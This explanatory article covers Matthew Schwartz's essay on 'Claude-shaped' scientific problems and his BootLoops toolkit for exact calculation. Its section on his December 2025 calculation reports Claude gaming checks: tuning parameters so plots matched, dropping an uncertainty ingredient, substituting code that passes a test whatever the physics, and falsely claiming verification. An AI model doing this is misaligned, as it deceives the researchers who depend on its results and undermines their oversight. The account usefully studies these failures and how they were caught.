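# Matthew Schwartz's "Claude-shaped science" essay and the BootLoops toolkit

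## Who Matthew Schwartz is and what he released in October 2026

*Claude-shaped science* (2026) is an essay by Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University, about how scientists should use artificial intelligence in their research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published it on its website as a guest post on 1 October 2026. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a given text, which lets it answer questions and write prose and computer code. Schwartz argues that scientists get too little out of these models when they expect them to work like human researchers, and that they should instead look for "Claude-shaped" problems, which suit what current models already do well.

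On the same day, Schwartz released BootLoops, a free collection of programs, documentation and working rules that a language model can use to carry out exact calculations. It came with a paper describing the toolkit and a set of companion manuscripts. In the manuscripts, which are his evidence that the approach works, Schwartz and his collaborators apply BootLoops to questions about particle collisions, evolutionary trees, Medicare ratings and many other subjects.

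### Schwartz and his ties to Anthropic

In an earlier essay for Anthropic's readers, *Vibe physics*, Schwartz introduced himself as a professor of physics at Harvard and a principal investigator at an institute for AI and physics funded by the US National Science Foundation. He is also a visiting researcher at Anthropic. He works on the theory of particle physics, especially the difficult integrals physicists use to calculate how likely a collision is to have a given outcome. In 2024 and 2025, he and several colleagues published two methods for finding the formula behind such an integral without integrating directly. One starts from the points where the integral stops varying smoothly, and the other fits a formula to extremely precise numerical values. BootLoops combines the two. Schwartz could therefore judge the toolkit's early results himself, but he needed other people's help to judge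 its results when it later moved into ecology, genetics and economics.

Schwartz is not writing as an outsider, since Anthropic funded the project, as Schwartz (2026) acknowledges in *BootLoops*, and hosts the essay, which has the company's product in its title. He adds that BootLoops is not an official Anthropic project and that Anthropic does not endorse the results or the views. The toolkit also works with rival companies' models, which pure marketing probably would not.

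AI wrote the BootLoops package, apart from the modified copies of public programs, which remain their authors' work. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, helped write the paper. Schwartz takes full responsibility for both the package and the paper. A reader therefore cannot assume that a person has read every line of the code, and has to ask how someone could check each result without trusting the model, Schwartz or Anthropic. Some of the results are easy to check this way, but his impressions of how well Claude works as a collaborator are nearly impossible to check, and the funding matters most for those.

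### What came out on 1 October

Version 1.0 of BootLoops appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, and *Cessez d'apprendre Python*, a French report from Goodtech, both give this version and licence.

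According to DeepTech深科技, Schwartz and 19 collaborators started from about 400 candidate problems and finished 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. In the paper on the toolkit, Schwartz reports results only for thirty Feynman integrals (each gives one diagram's contribution to the probability of a particle collision) and a theorem about an integral from the theory of random walks. For everything else, he describes the calculation and refers the reader to a companion manuscript. He lists seventeen of these in his references, eleven that he wrote alone and six with specialists such as the evolutionary biologist Scott Edwards and the statistician Subhabrata Sen.

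### Agents and harnesses

Most people use a language model as a chatbot, typing a question and getting text back. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It issues a command, reads the output, and decides what to do next.

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, is a familiar example. Suppose a user asks it to find out why a program crashes. The model writes a command to open the relevant file. Claude Code runs the command on the user's computer and returns the file's contents to the model as text. The model then proposes a change, and Claude Code applies it, runs the program again, and sends any new error message back to the model. This can continue for minutes or hours without the user typing anything. The harness is the software around the model that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output.

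DeepTech深科技 compares BootLoops with Claude Code and with Codex, the OpenAI equivalent. The comparison is a little loose, because BootLoops can also run inside one of those products. Goodtech describes it as a set of instruments that agents such as Claude Code, Cursor or Codex can operate. In that arrangement, Claude Code still passes information between the model and the programs, while BootLoops supplies specialised programs and plain instruction files that explain when to use each one. Schwartz nevertheless calls BootLoops a harness, and describes it as "living" because people and models keep adding programs to it. The model does not change from one problem to the next, so any improvement is in the toolkit.

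He also keeps the roles of the two parts strictly separate. The model plans the work and writes code, while the programs compute every number. This matters because a language model can produce a wrong number as fluently as a right one. The rule removes only one source of error, since a model can still choose the wrong program or write a faulty new one.

### Exact answers, random samples and rounded numbers

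BootLoops exists largely to replace two kinds of approximation that scientists often settle for, random sampling and rounding.

An exact calculation of the chance that two fair dice add up to seven lists all 36 outcomes, counts the six that add up to seven, and returns 1/6. A Monte Carlo calculation simulates throws and counts how often the total is seven. After 10,000 throws it might return 0.163 or 0.170, since the typical error at that sample size is about 0.004. Each further digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many throws. No number of throws can establish that totals of six and eight are exactly equally likely, but the full list shows five outcomes for each.

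Researchers use Monte Carlo because the full list is usually too long in real problems, or because they know of no formula. Schwartz notes that researchers who study evolutionary trees have relied on it for thirty years to compare one tree with another, and that the error bars on the results are themselves estimates.

Rounding is harder to notice. Computers ordinarily handle fractions in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about sixteen in the standard format) and rounds off the rest after every operation. One third becomes 0.3333333333333333. Usually this does no harm. Schwartz uses a standard example from numerical analysis, Muller's recurrence, to show how badly it can go wrong. Each term of the sequence comes from the two before it:

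$$x_n = 111 - \frac{1}{x_{n-1}}\left(1130 - \frac{3000}{x_{n-2}}\right).$$

The sequence starts with $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = -4$. With exact fractions, the next three terms are 37/2, 347/37 and 2707/347, or about 18.5, 9.38 and 7.80, and later terms approach 6. The exact value of $x_{100}$ is a fraction with 79 digits on top and 78 below, approximately 6.000000016, but an ordinary program with sixteen-digit arithmetic returns 100 for that term.

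The program has no bug. Every sequence that obeys this rule has the form

$$x_n = \frac{a\cdot 100^{\,n+1} + b\cdot 6^{\,n+1} + c\cdot 5^{\,n+1}}{a\cdot 100^{\,n} + b\cdot 6^{\,n} + c\cdot 5^{\,n}},$$

and the starting values 2 and −4 make $a$ exactly zero, so that the powers of 6 win in the long run. The first rounding error has the same effect as making $a$ very slightly different from zero. From then on the false part grows by a factor of 100/6, or about seventeen, at every step. An error in the sixteenth digit needs only about thirteen steps to reach the first.

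Even with fifty digits of working precision, the computer returns 100. The error grows by a factor with more than 120 digits by $x_{100}$, which fits Schwartz's observation that the answer comes out near 6 only beyond roughly 120 digits of precision. The more serious problem is that the wrong answer looks as plausible as the right one.

Ball arithmetic deals with this by attaching a proven error bound to every number and widening the bound whenever the computer rounds. At a working precision of sixteen or fifty digits, the bound on $x_{100}$ becomes infinite, so the user can see that none of the digits is reliable. The BootLoops program for ball arithmetic is called Baller. When Schwartz asked it for sixteen digits of $x_{100}$, it raised its working precision from 30 digits to 240 and certified the value 6.0000000160995649.

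For BootLoops, an exact calculation is therefore one that returns an exact number or formula, or a number with a proven bound on its error. "Exact" describes only the arithmetic, so the assumptions behind a calculation can still be wrong. The answer 1/6 is right for fair dice, but a loaded pair needs a different calculation. Similarly, a biologist who removes all the noise from a calculation about a forest still has to check whether the equations describe the trees.

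### From one supervised calculation to a toolkit

The work behind the October release took less than a year:

- In December 2025 Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together.
- On 23 March 2026 Anthropic published his account of it, *Vibe physics* (2026), in which he reported that the paper had taken two weeks instead of the usual year.
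- In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted his first impressions of the model around the 10th of that month.
- Over the summer, DeepTech深科技 reports, Schwartz set out to learn whether the new model's skill in computer security would carry over to scientific computing. He had it gather scattered methods for particle physics into one toolkit, then took the toolkit into other fields.
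- On 1 October 2026 the essay, the toolkit and the paper appeared.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. By December it was the company's strongest public model, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first.

Schwartz's evidence varies greatly in strength. His description of working with Claude is one scientist's testimony about a product whose maker pays for the project. The thirty Feynman integrals are much firmer evidence, because anyone with the right software can check his formulas digit by digit against independent numerical values. A proof that a certain formula cannot exist and a search meant to cover every possible case both depend on the argument and the code that carries it out. Exact statistics for evolutionary trees remove sampling noise from a comparison, but the comparison still depends on all the same assumptions.

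Calculations from measurements of a tropical forest or human genomes can also be correct and still tell specialists nothing they care about. Anthropic acknowledges this in its summary of *Claude-shaped science*, which calls many of the connections Claude found "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first". The audits of economics papers, Medicare ratings and ozone readings are easier to judge because other people can repeat them from the published inputs. No single manuscript among the 36 can show what happened to the other candidates among the 400. Finding out whether scientists in general would gain from working this way requires studies of many papers and researchers, beyond Schwartz's own work.

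## The argument: choose problems that suit the model

*Claude-shaped science* opens with a puzzle. Language models get better every few months and have begun to solve problems that resisted people for decades, yet academic scientists who try them on their own research often feel a disconnect. Schwartz puts this down to a bad fit between what scientists want from the models and what the models do well. Going by the account in DeepTech深科技, his argument has four steps:

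1. Current models are good at science, but they are not scientists.
2. Scientists nevertheless ask them to think and work like human colleagues.
3. Because the request fits the model badly, most of the effort comes to nothing.
4. Scientists should therefore stop trying to turn the model into a colleague, and look for problems that suit it as it is.

Schwartz first separates the tasks that make up research, such as deriving a formula or writing a program, from the job of deciding which tasks are worth doing. A model can be excellent at the tasks but poor at choosing among them.

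It is harder to show that scientists ask for a colleague and lose most of their effort. Schwartz argues mainly from the calculation he supervised in December 2025, when he had to correct the model's text sentence by sentence. Larger studies give a more mixed picture. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, which looks more like asking for an assistant than a colleague. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. The savings are self-reported, and both teams include employees of companies that sell the models (OpenAI and Google). Still, saving seven hours a week is hard to reconcile with losing most of the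 effort. The argument seems to apply best to people who, like Schwartz, attempt a whole research project with the model as junior partner.

### Impedance mismatch

Schwartz calls the bad fit an impedance mismatch, a term from physics. *Impedance Matching* (Hillis, 2017) defines impedance as a measure of how strongly a system resists the inflow of energy. When a wave reaches a boundary between two systems with very different impedances, most of its energy bounces back, as ripples do from the wall of a swimming pool.

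For sound, the impedance $Z$ of a material is its density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. If a sound wave meets a boundary head-on, the share of its power that crosses is

$$T = \frac{4Z_1Z_2}{(Z_1+Z_2)^2}.$$

With equal impedances $T$ is 1, and everything crosses. Air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and carries sound at about 343 metres per second, so its impedance is about 412 in standard units. For water the figures are 1,000 and 1,480, which give 1,480,000. Then

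$$T = \frac{4 \times 412 \times 1{,}480{,}000}{(412 + 1{,}480{,}000)^2} \approx 0.0011,$$

or about 0.1 percent. The other 99.9 percent reflects off the surface, which is why a swimmer under water hears so little of a conversation at the poolside.

Air and water both carry sound well, but the surface between them reflects 99.9 percent of it. Shouting doesn't help, because the surface reflects the same share of a louder sound. This part of the analogy works because, if Schwartz is right, a scientist similarly gains little by writing longer and longer instructions to make a model behave like a colleague.

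Engineers usually deal with a mismatch by putting something in between. Hillis gives the example of a car's transmission, which turns the engine's fast rotation into the slower, stronger rotation the wheels need. He also cites the anti-reflective coating on a lens, which in its simplest form works perfectly for only one colour of light. BootLoops is rather like the coating, in that it connects scientists and models well for one family of calculations. So Schwartz both chooses suitable problems and has built a tool that makes more problems suitable.

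The analogy has other limits. Nobody can measure the impedance of a scientist or a language model, so the claim that most of the effort is wasted is an impression, even though the formula looks exact. The impedance of water is also fixed, whereas Schwartz went from using Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in about half a year, and a problem that suited neither him nor the model in winter could suit both by summer.

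More seriously, a problem can suit the model well enough for the model to solve it completely, yet nobody in the field may have any use for the answer. This is similar to the dummy load that radio engineers use to test transmitters, a resistor matched to the transmitter so that it absorbs all the power, but only turns it into heat.

### A test for a Claude-shaped problem

The description of Claude-shaped problems as ones that suit current models is too loose to guide anyone, because people can call any success Claude-shaped afterward. To be useful, the idea has to help researchers tell which problems are suitable before they begin work, which requires Schwartz's assessment of the model.

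*The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Schwartz credits Claude with broad knowledge, fluent coding, current mathematics and statistics, and the ability to read papers and their appendices quickly. But he found it no help with deep conceptual questions, and better at finding connections between two fields than at judging their value. It also leaned towards old, highly cited debates and was unreliable at estimating how long a calculation would take. DeepTech深科技 adds that in particle physics it kept to integrals whose answers need only the simplest functions, logarithms, until Schwartz pushed it to try harder ones.

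Five questions follow fairly directly from this list:

1. Is the problem precise enough for specialists to agree on what would count as an answer? Claude did not help Schwartz with conceptual questions, so a person has to settle those first.
2. Do the methods already exist, even if they lie scattered across several fields?
3. Is the main obstacle labour, such as coding, reading or long algebra?
4. Can someone check the answer cheaply, without trusting the model?
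5. Does anyone who works in the field want the answer? Claude judges this badly, and so may an outsider who operates it.

An elliptic Feynman integral is an example of a problem that suits the model. Its answer involves functions that mathematicians first met when they measured the circumference of an ellipse. The problem is precise, since the integral has a definite value for each choice of masses and energies. The methods come from physics, mathematics and computer science, and hardly anyone has mastered all of them. The work requires a great deal of new code, but checking the result takes only two scripts. Particle physicists need such integrals to compare theory with collider data.

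This problem meets all the criteria, and its history fits the argument. As far as Schwartz knows, nobody had obtained an elliptic integral purely by the bootstrap, which means listing every form the answer could take and using constraints to rule out all but one. He thinks the method would have worked all along, but no one had combined the necessary knowledge.

Whether a certain drug slows vision loss in people with dry macular degeneration, an eye disease common in old age, is a precise question. Patients badly want the answer, and statisticians know how to design the trial. But the main obstacle is time and money, because doctors have to recruit patients and follow them for years, and no script can check the result. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast. In mathematics, a program can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and test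 each at negligible cost, while in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

A model can still help with the drug by searching the literature for candidates or calculating exactly how often a proposed trial design would lead to approval of a useless treatment. That calculation passes the test on its own if the people running the trial want it. So the test is probably most useful for dividing a large problem into pieces and deciding which to give the model.

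### Carrying methods from one field to another

In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz argues more broadly that such problems often arise because an exact method already exists in a field far from the people who need it, and few humans know both fields. A language model can draw on some knowledge from every field and apply the method where it is needed.

His main example is that many Feynman integrals happen to have the same form as the integrals statisticians and biologists use to weigh hypotheses against counted data. In both, the integrand is a product of polynomials, each raised to some power. Physicists had developed exact methods for their integrals, while biologists mostly estimated theirs by random sampling. Another example is the grouping problem behind Medicare's star ratings. An exact method has been available since 1958, but the usual programs use shortcuts that may not find the best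 grouping.

The geometrical idea of a convex hull helps to show how far this claim reaches. Push some pins into a board and stretch a rubber band around them. The convex hull of the pins is the band together with everything inside it. In symbols, it contains every point

$$w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n,$$

where the $p_i$ are the pins and the weights $w_i$ are at least zero and add up to 1. With pins at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) lies in the hull, because it is half of the first pin plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) lies outside, and no choice of weights reaches it.

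If each pin stands for an established method or result, the bare board inside the band is work that nobody has done although all the ingredients are available. Schwartz claims that models can fill in much of it. He claims no more than this for the toolkit, and says that no single ingredient of its methods is new. All 36 manuscripts could therefore be correct and valuable without providing any evidence about ideas outside the band.

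Some people doubt that models can reach those at all. The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, accepts that computers make discoveries within a closed space, where someone has supplied clean data or fixed rules, and that some of these discoveries are beyond human endurance. But he argues that scientists also have to agree on what counts as data, and that they invent new language together to do this. His example is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. It found the pattern in data that already fitted the laws and that someone else had separated from noise. A little practical evidence also supports this doubt. *ai and practice of theoretical physics* (2026), a post on a physics blog, describes a colleague who found the tools much less effective on underexplored higher-dimensional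 problems. But this is one anecdote from March 2026, before Claude Fable 5.

This picture is hard to apply because ideas do not come with coordinates, so it is often impossible to tell whether a new one was inside the band. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi were stuck on the jamming problem, which concerns disordered systems that suddenly turn rigid, and they asked Claude for a solution. *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude's first proof contained many errors, but the approach looked promising, and the two physicists followed it to a surprisingly simple answer. Claude may have only combined known pieces, though people can say this about most good ideas in hindsight. Either way, the case doesn't fit well with Schwartz's list of strengths and weaknesses, because the model supplied the useful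 idea and got the technical work wrong.

Models also explore the inside of the band unevenly. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports on 6,749 scientists who rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist), though this requires no new concepts and humans do it more freely. Models that reason before answering explored more widely than those that do not, so some of this narrowness may disappear as models improve.

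### If models can solve famous problems anyway

The models' own success is the most obvious challenge to Schwartz's argument. He opens by mentioning that an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's well-known 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to the introduction to Collins's essay, OpenAI has also reported that one of its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though many mathematicians have criticised that claim. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. If models can solve such problems, scientists might do better to give models their hardest questions, whether or not those questions suit the model.

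Schwartz can answer that these problems fit the models very well. Each has an exact statement, mathematicians can check a proposed proof regardless of where it came from, and they agreed long ago that the answer mattered. But the Erdős result does undermine the requirement that the methods already exist. A test that excluded that conjecture for lack of a known method would have been a bad one, so a yes to the second of the five questions should count in a problem's favor but not be required. His finding that Claude could not help with deep conceptual questions also looks more like a result about one model in one summer than a lasting fact.

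Hard computation raises fewer doubts of this kind. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that progress in mathematics comes from new ideas, and that nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. Von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, therefore challenged AI companies to do a calculation that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed out of reach in practice. Claude completed it about a month later. Von Hippel knew the field and wanted to see the problem solved, which makes this an ideal example of Schwartz's advice, although Anthropic published this essay too.

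The problems that suit the model will keep changing as models improve, so anyone who follows the advice in 2027 will have to list the model's strengths again. Some of the test should still apply, because a stronger model does not make a clinical trial much shorter, and researchers in a field still have to decide what they want to know. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify what AI produces. If those reports are accurate, easy checking will become more important as the models improve.

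### Whether the tool ends up choosing the science

A second worry is that researchers who pick problems to suit a tool will neglect more important ones. Some evidence suggests that AI already narrows research. A *Nature* study of 41 million papers, quoted in *The Real Reason Science is Broken*, found that scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 percent and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22 percent. Zinner points out that most of the papers predate generative AI, so the study cannot show how language models affect research. Evans analysed 39 million papers up to 2025 and found that the range of ideas narrowed after ChatGPT's release, but other things also changed in those years.

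Schwartz's method seems especially exposed to this, because he asked Claude to find problems as well as solve them. If a model is biased toward old, highly cited debates, the problems it suggests will probably come from them. His request is not unusual. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring research directions often ask AI what to investigate, whereas those working on a specific question usually bring it themselves.

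One reply is that every instrument steers research. Astronomers with telescopes study what telescopes can see, and few people object to that. *Context Widows*, an essay on language models and institutions, uses Galileo's telescope to argue that the uses of a technology depend on the institutions that adopt it and on how they already measure success. A university that rewards the number of papers will get more papers from BootLoops, whatever Schwartz intends. Schwartz can also reply that carrying methods between fields broadens research, since it introduces researchers to work they would never have read. The *Nature* study cannot test whether BootLoops has that effect.

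Schwartz's best reply is to involve a domain expert, a scientist trained in the result's field. In almost every project outside physics, he found that a correct result became interesting only after such an expert had redirected the work. This helps, but in the projects he describes in most detail, the expert arrived after Claude had finished the first calculation. Asking an expert beforehand takes little more than an email and would have saved some of the computing. It would also leave the choice of problem with someone who does not need the tool to look useful.

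### Fully autonomous research

Some researchers want to remove the human from the process rather than find better work for the human and the model to share. Schwartz names three of their systems in the BootLoops paper. FunSearch pairs a language model with a program that scores its proposals, and it has found new constructions in combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements. The AI Scientist takes a machine-learning project from the first idea to the written paper. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, worked in a cycle of reading, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing data. It proposed a drug for dry macular degeneration, which laboratory experiments then supported.

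BootLoops has a more modest aim, since Schwartz designed it for a model under human supervision. In his March essay, he wrote that AI was "not doing end-to-end science yet". He could add that even autonomous systems need problems that suit them. FunSearch works because a program can score each proposal immediately, so its problems pass the checking part of the test by design. Robin's proposal passed a laboratory test, but finding out whether the drug helps patients is still slow. Zitnik is hopeful about such systems and notes that several have produced findings confirmed in the laboratory, but says that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

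An autonomous system also needs a way to decide which results deserve more work. Evans found that automated evaluators, including the most advanced models, agreed only weakly with expert judgement of scientific ideas, which supports Schwartz's reliance on people. But a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings in the same study beat the most advanced models by up to 27 percent, and agreed with the experts about as well as human peer reviewers agree with one another. Taste may therefore be easier to teach than Schwartz's experience suggests, at least for ideas that resemble the ones scientists have already rated.

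## What happened when Schwartz worked with Claude

Schwartz's advice comes mainly from his work with Claude on a calculation he supervised in the last two weeks of December 2025 and on BootLoops, which he built in the summer of 2026. He is the only witness to most of this work, and Anthropic published both accounts. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) also disclose in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* that Schwartz worked on that project as a contractor for Anthropic. His testimony is still useful, partly because he describes Claude's failures in more detail than its successes.

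### The calculation of December 2025

When an electron collides at high energy with a positron, its antimatter counterpart, a spray of particles comes out. The C-parameter is a single number that describes the shape of the spray:

$$C = 3(\lambda_1\lambda_2 + \lambda_2\lambda_3 + \lambda_3\lambda_1).$$

The three λs add up to 1 and measure how much of the particles' momentum flows along each of three perpendicular directions. If the particles all fly out back to back along one line, the λs are 1, 0 and 0, and C is 0. If they spread evenly in all directions, each λ is 1/3 and C is 1. If three particles share the energy equally and leave at 120 degrees to one another, the λs are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and C is 3/4.

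The theoretical prediction breaks down at C = 3/4. Physicists calculate the distribution of C in successive approximations, and the first useful one includes only three particles. Three particles always lie in a plane, where C cannot exceed 3/4, so the predicted distribution stops abruptly there. Real sprays contain more particles and can have values of C above 3/4. Later approximations allow for this, but they add terms that grow without limit near 3/4. Physicists call this feature a Sudakov shoulder.

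The remedy is resummation, which means finding the pattern in the worst terms of every approximation and adding them all up at once. In a simplified version, the terms follow the series

$$1 - x + \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{x^3}{6} + \dots = e^{-x},$$

where $x$ grows as C approaches the shoulder. At $x = 10$ the first three terms add up to 41, while the whole series adds up to about 0.00005. Schwartz wanted a formula of this kind for the C-parameter.

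Schwartz chose the problem because he would have given it to a second-year graduate student. The methods were known, and he was confident he could do the calculation himself and check every step. He first asked all the leading models to write the complete paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then coached Claude Opus 4.5 under rules that allowed him only to type instructions into Claude Code. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on calculations by OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini if he had obtained those with text prompts too.

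Claude, GPT and Gemini each drafted a plan, and Schwartz had them merge the drafts into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved the result of each task in a separate file and wrote a summary for each stage, so that it could look up earlier work instead of holding everything in the text it was processing. It went through the seven stages in about two and a half hours, though it said it was ready for the second stage after finishing only seven of the 14 tasks in the first. By the end of the third day, it had produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

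The paper took two weeks, over 110 drafts and 36 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It came out on 5 January 2026. Schwartz says it makes predictions that experiments can test and contains a new factorization theorem, a formula that splits a collision into parts that physicists can calculate separately. He wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server's rules forbid this because a language model cannot take responsibility for a paper.

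### How Claude faked results

The first draft looked professional, and its plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of finding the errors.

The uncertainty band was the clearest case. Schwartz had asked Claude to draw a band around the prediction by varying three ingredients of the calculation in the standard way. Claude decided that one of them made the band too wide and left it out, then altered the curve to make it look smoother. When Schwartz asked it to verify some formulas, it wrote documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. In the code, it replaced a complicated formula with a simple product that would pass one of the tests whether or not the physics was right.

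Claude's most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which the rest of the paper depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The error looked natural, and Schwartz missed it at first. It took him hours to confirm that the formula was the problem. He then told Claude which part was wrong and that it had to derive a new one from first principles. Claude did so and corrected the results that followed from it.

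He caught the errors in several ways:

- He read the draft as a specialist and questioned whatever looked odd, such as a term with the logarithm of 3. Claude then admitted that it had been masking a problem.
- He repeated the same request to check for errors until Claude found nothing new, because it tended to stop after the first one.
- He told Claude which standard cross-checks to run. It did each in about five minutes, and each exposed mistakes in the equations or the code.
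- He had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations.

The last method worked less well than one might expect. Agreement among all three models was a good sign, but in a few cases they all missed the same terms. For example, none could account for a stray logarithm of 4π. The models have probably learned from many of the same textbooks and papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three physicists would be. However, GPT solved the hardest integral in the paper after Claude had failed to set it up properly.

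Physicists usually take a match between a theoretical curve and a simulation as good evidence for the theory. Here the match meant very little, because Claude could change the curve until it fitted. So a supervisor needs at least one check that the model cannot influence. Schwartz could check the results against his own knowledge of the physics, but it still took him about a week to get them right. Someone who uses Claude in an unfamiliar field has no such check. BootLoops addresses part of this problem by using fixed programs to calculate the numbers.

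Written rules helped only slightly. Schwartz instructed Claude to either show each calculation or admit that it did not know, but it still claimed to have verified things it had not. Liao and colleagues found that scientists ask ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests, and more often when the request demands more scientific expertise. That may be plenty for editing an abstract, but it would have been far too little for this calculation, because Claude's false results came with assurances that everything was correct.

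### How much time he saved

Schwartz's summary says that the paper took two weeks instead of the usual year. He later estimates that without Claude it would have taken one to two years with a student, or three to five months alone. Two weeks is 26 to 52 times faster than his estimate for working with a student, and roughly 6 to 11 times faster than his estimate for working alone. He settles on tenfold, which is consistent with the solo estimate. That comparison is fairer because an experienced physicist worked on the problem in both cases.

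Nobody did the calculation without AI, so all of these numbers are guesses. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reports that scientists surveyed by OpenAI believed ChatGPT let them complete research tasks almost twice as fast. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted such reports, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. About 45 percent of the respondents also said the time they spent checking and correcting answers limited the tool's value.

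Schwartz is an enthusiast. He wrote that the paper might be the most important of his career because of its method, and that there was no going back. But even if he overestimates the time saved by a factor of three, the calculation took two weeks instead of a month and a half. His estimate is also more credible than most because he has supervised many similar projects and knows roughly how long they take.

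The figure is harder to extend to research as a whole. By March 2026, Schwartz was using language models for all of his research and usually had four or five projects open in separate windows. He had moved on to more ambitious problems, and most of these attempts failed, so he was not finishing a paper every two weeks.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

In the December experiment, Schwartz chose the problem and pushed Claude through it. By the summer, according to the introduction to *Claude-shaped science*, he had "stopped fighting Claude" and let it look for problems that suited it. Zinner reports that as the particle physics toolkit grew, Schwartz prompted Claude to look beyond physics.

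| | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Problem | One, which Schwartz chose | About 400 candidates, with Claude helping in the search |
| Source of the numbers | An old simulation program and new code by Claude | Programs for exact calculation in BootLoops |
| Person who could judge the result | Schwartz | Schwartz in physics, specialists in other fields |
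| Output | One paper in two weeks | 36 manuscripts in three months, with 19 collaborators |
| Faults | False claims of verification, losing sight of the goal, giving in to pressure | Little help with deep concepts, poor judgement of what matters, poor estimates of time |

The summer produced nearly three manuscripts a week, compared with one every two weeks. This difference may overstate the gain in productivity, because twenty people contributed to the summer's manuscripts and a short exact calculation may be far less work than a new theorem about collisions.

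Claude's weak judgement stands out in both accounts. In March, Schwartz said that models lacked taste, an experienced scientist's sense of which directions will lead somewhere. He thought they were already very creative but had no idea yet what an interesting problem was. After the summer, he still found Claude better at spotting connections between fields than at judging their value. This is probably his most dependable observation, because it held even though the model, the problems and the tools had all changed.

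His accounts are less informative about honesty. An exact program gives a model fewer numbers to adjust, so even a model with the same bad habits would have had fewer chances to fake a result. It is therefore hard to tell how much credit belongs to the new model and how much to the toolkit.

In March, Schwartz complained that the successes of autonomous AI scientists seemed forced, because their makers ran hundreds or thousands of trials and called the best one interesting. The search that started from 400 candidates and produced 36 finished manuscripts is open to a similar complaint. He can reply that specialists helped decide which results were interesting, at least in the projects that had specialists.

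### How much of the difference came from better problems

If the summer went better than December, Schwartz's choice of problems is only one possible reason. He also had a stronger model, a toolkit, more collaborators and another half a year of practice.

The December problem was fairly Claude-shaped. It was precise, its methods existed, the main obstacle was labour, and particle physicists wanted the answer. It fell short only because checking the work was laborious. The simulation provided a partial check, but Claude controlled the comparison, and Schwartz had to examine the rest by hand. Most of the trouble he describes came from this difficulty in checking. The December experiment is therefore good evidence for his advice to prefer problems with easy, independent checks, but much weaker evidence for the rest of his advice, because the problem already met his other requirements and the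 work was still slow and frustrating.

The user's expertise may also matter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. This is a correlation, and experts may bring tasks that are easier to delegate. But it fits the December experiment, in which Schwartz could fix the central formula with a brief instruction once he knew what was wrong. It also suggests that Claude would have done less per instruction for him in ecology or economics, where he is not an expert, so the toolkit and the stronger model may have had to compensate.

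A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. Someone could give Claude Fable 5 a new problem like the December one, without BootLoops, and count how many corrections it needs. They could also give Claude Opus 4.5 one of the summer problems with the toolkit, which Schwartz designed to work with any language model. If the old model did well on the summer problem and the new one still needed many corrections on the December kind, the choice of problem would deserve more of the credit, though the toolkit would deserve some too. The original Sudakov shoulder problem would no longer be a fair test, because newer models may have been trained on the published paper.

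### What other scientists use Claude for

One physicist's experience cannot establish whether scientists in general ask models for the wrong things. Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues provide better evidence in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (November 2026). They analysed 207,049 research sessions on personal accounts from August and September 2026, about 129,000 in Claude's general interface and the other 78,000 in Claude Code.

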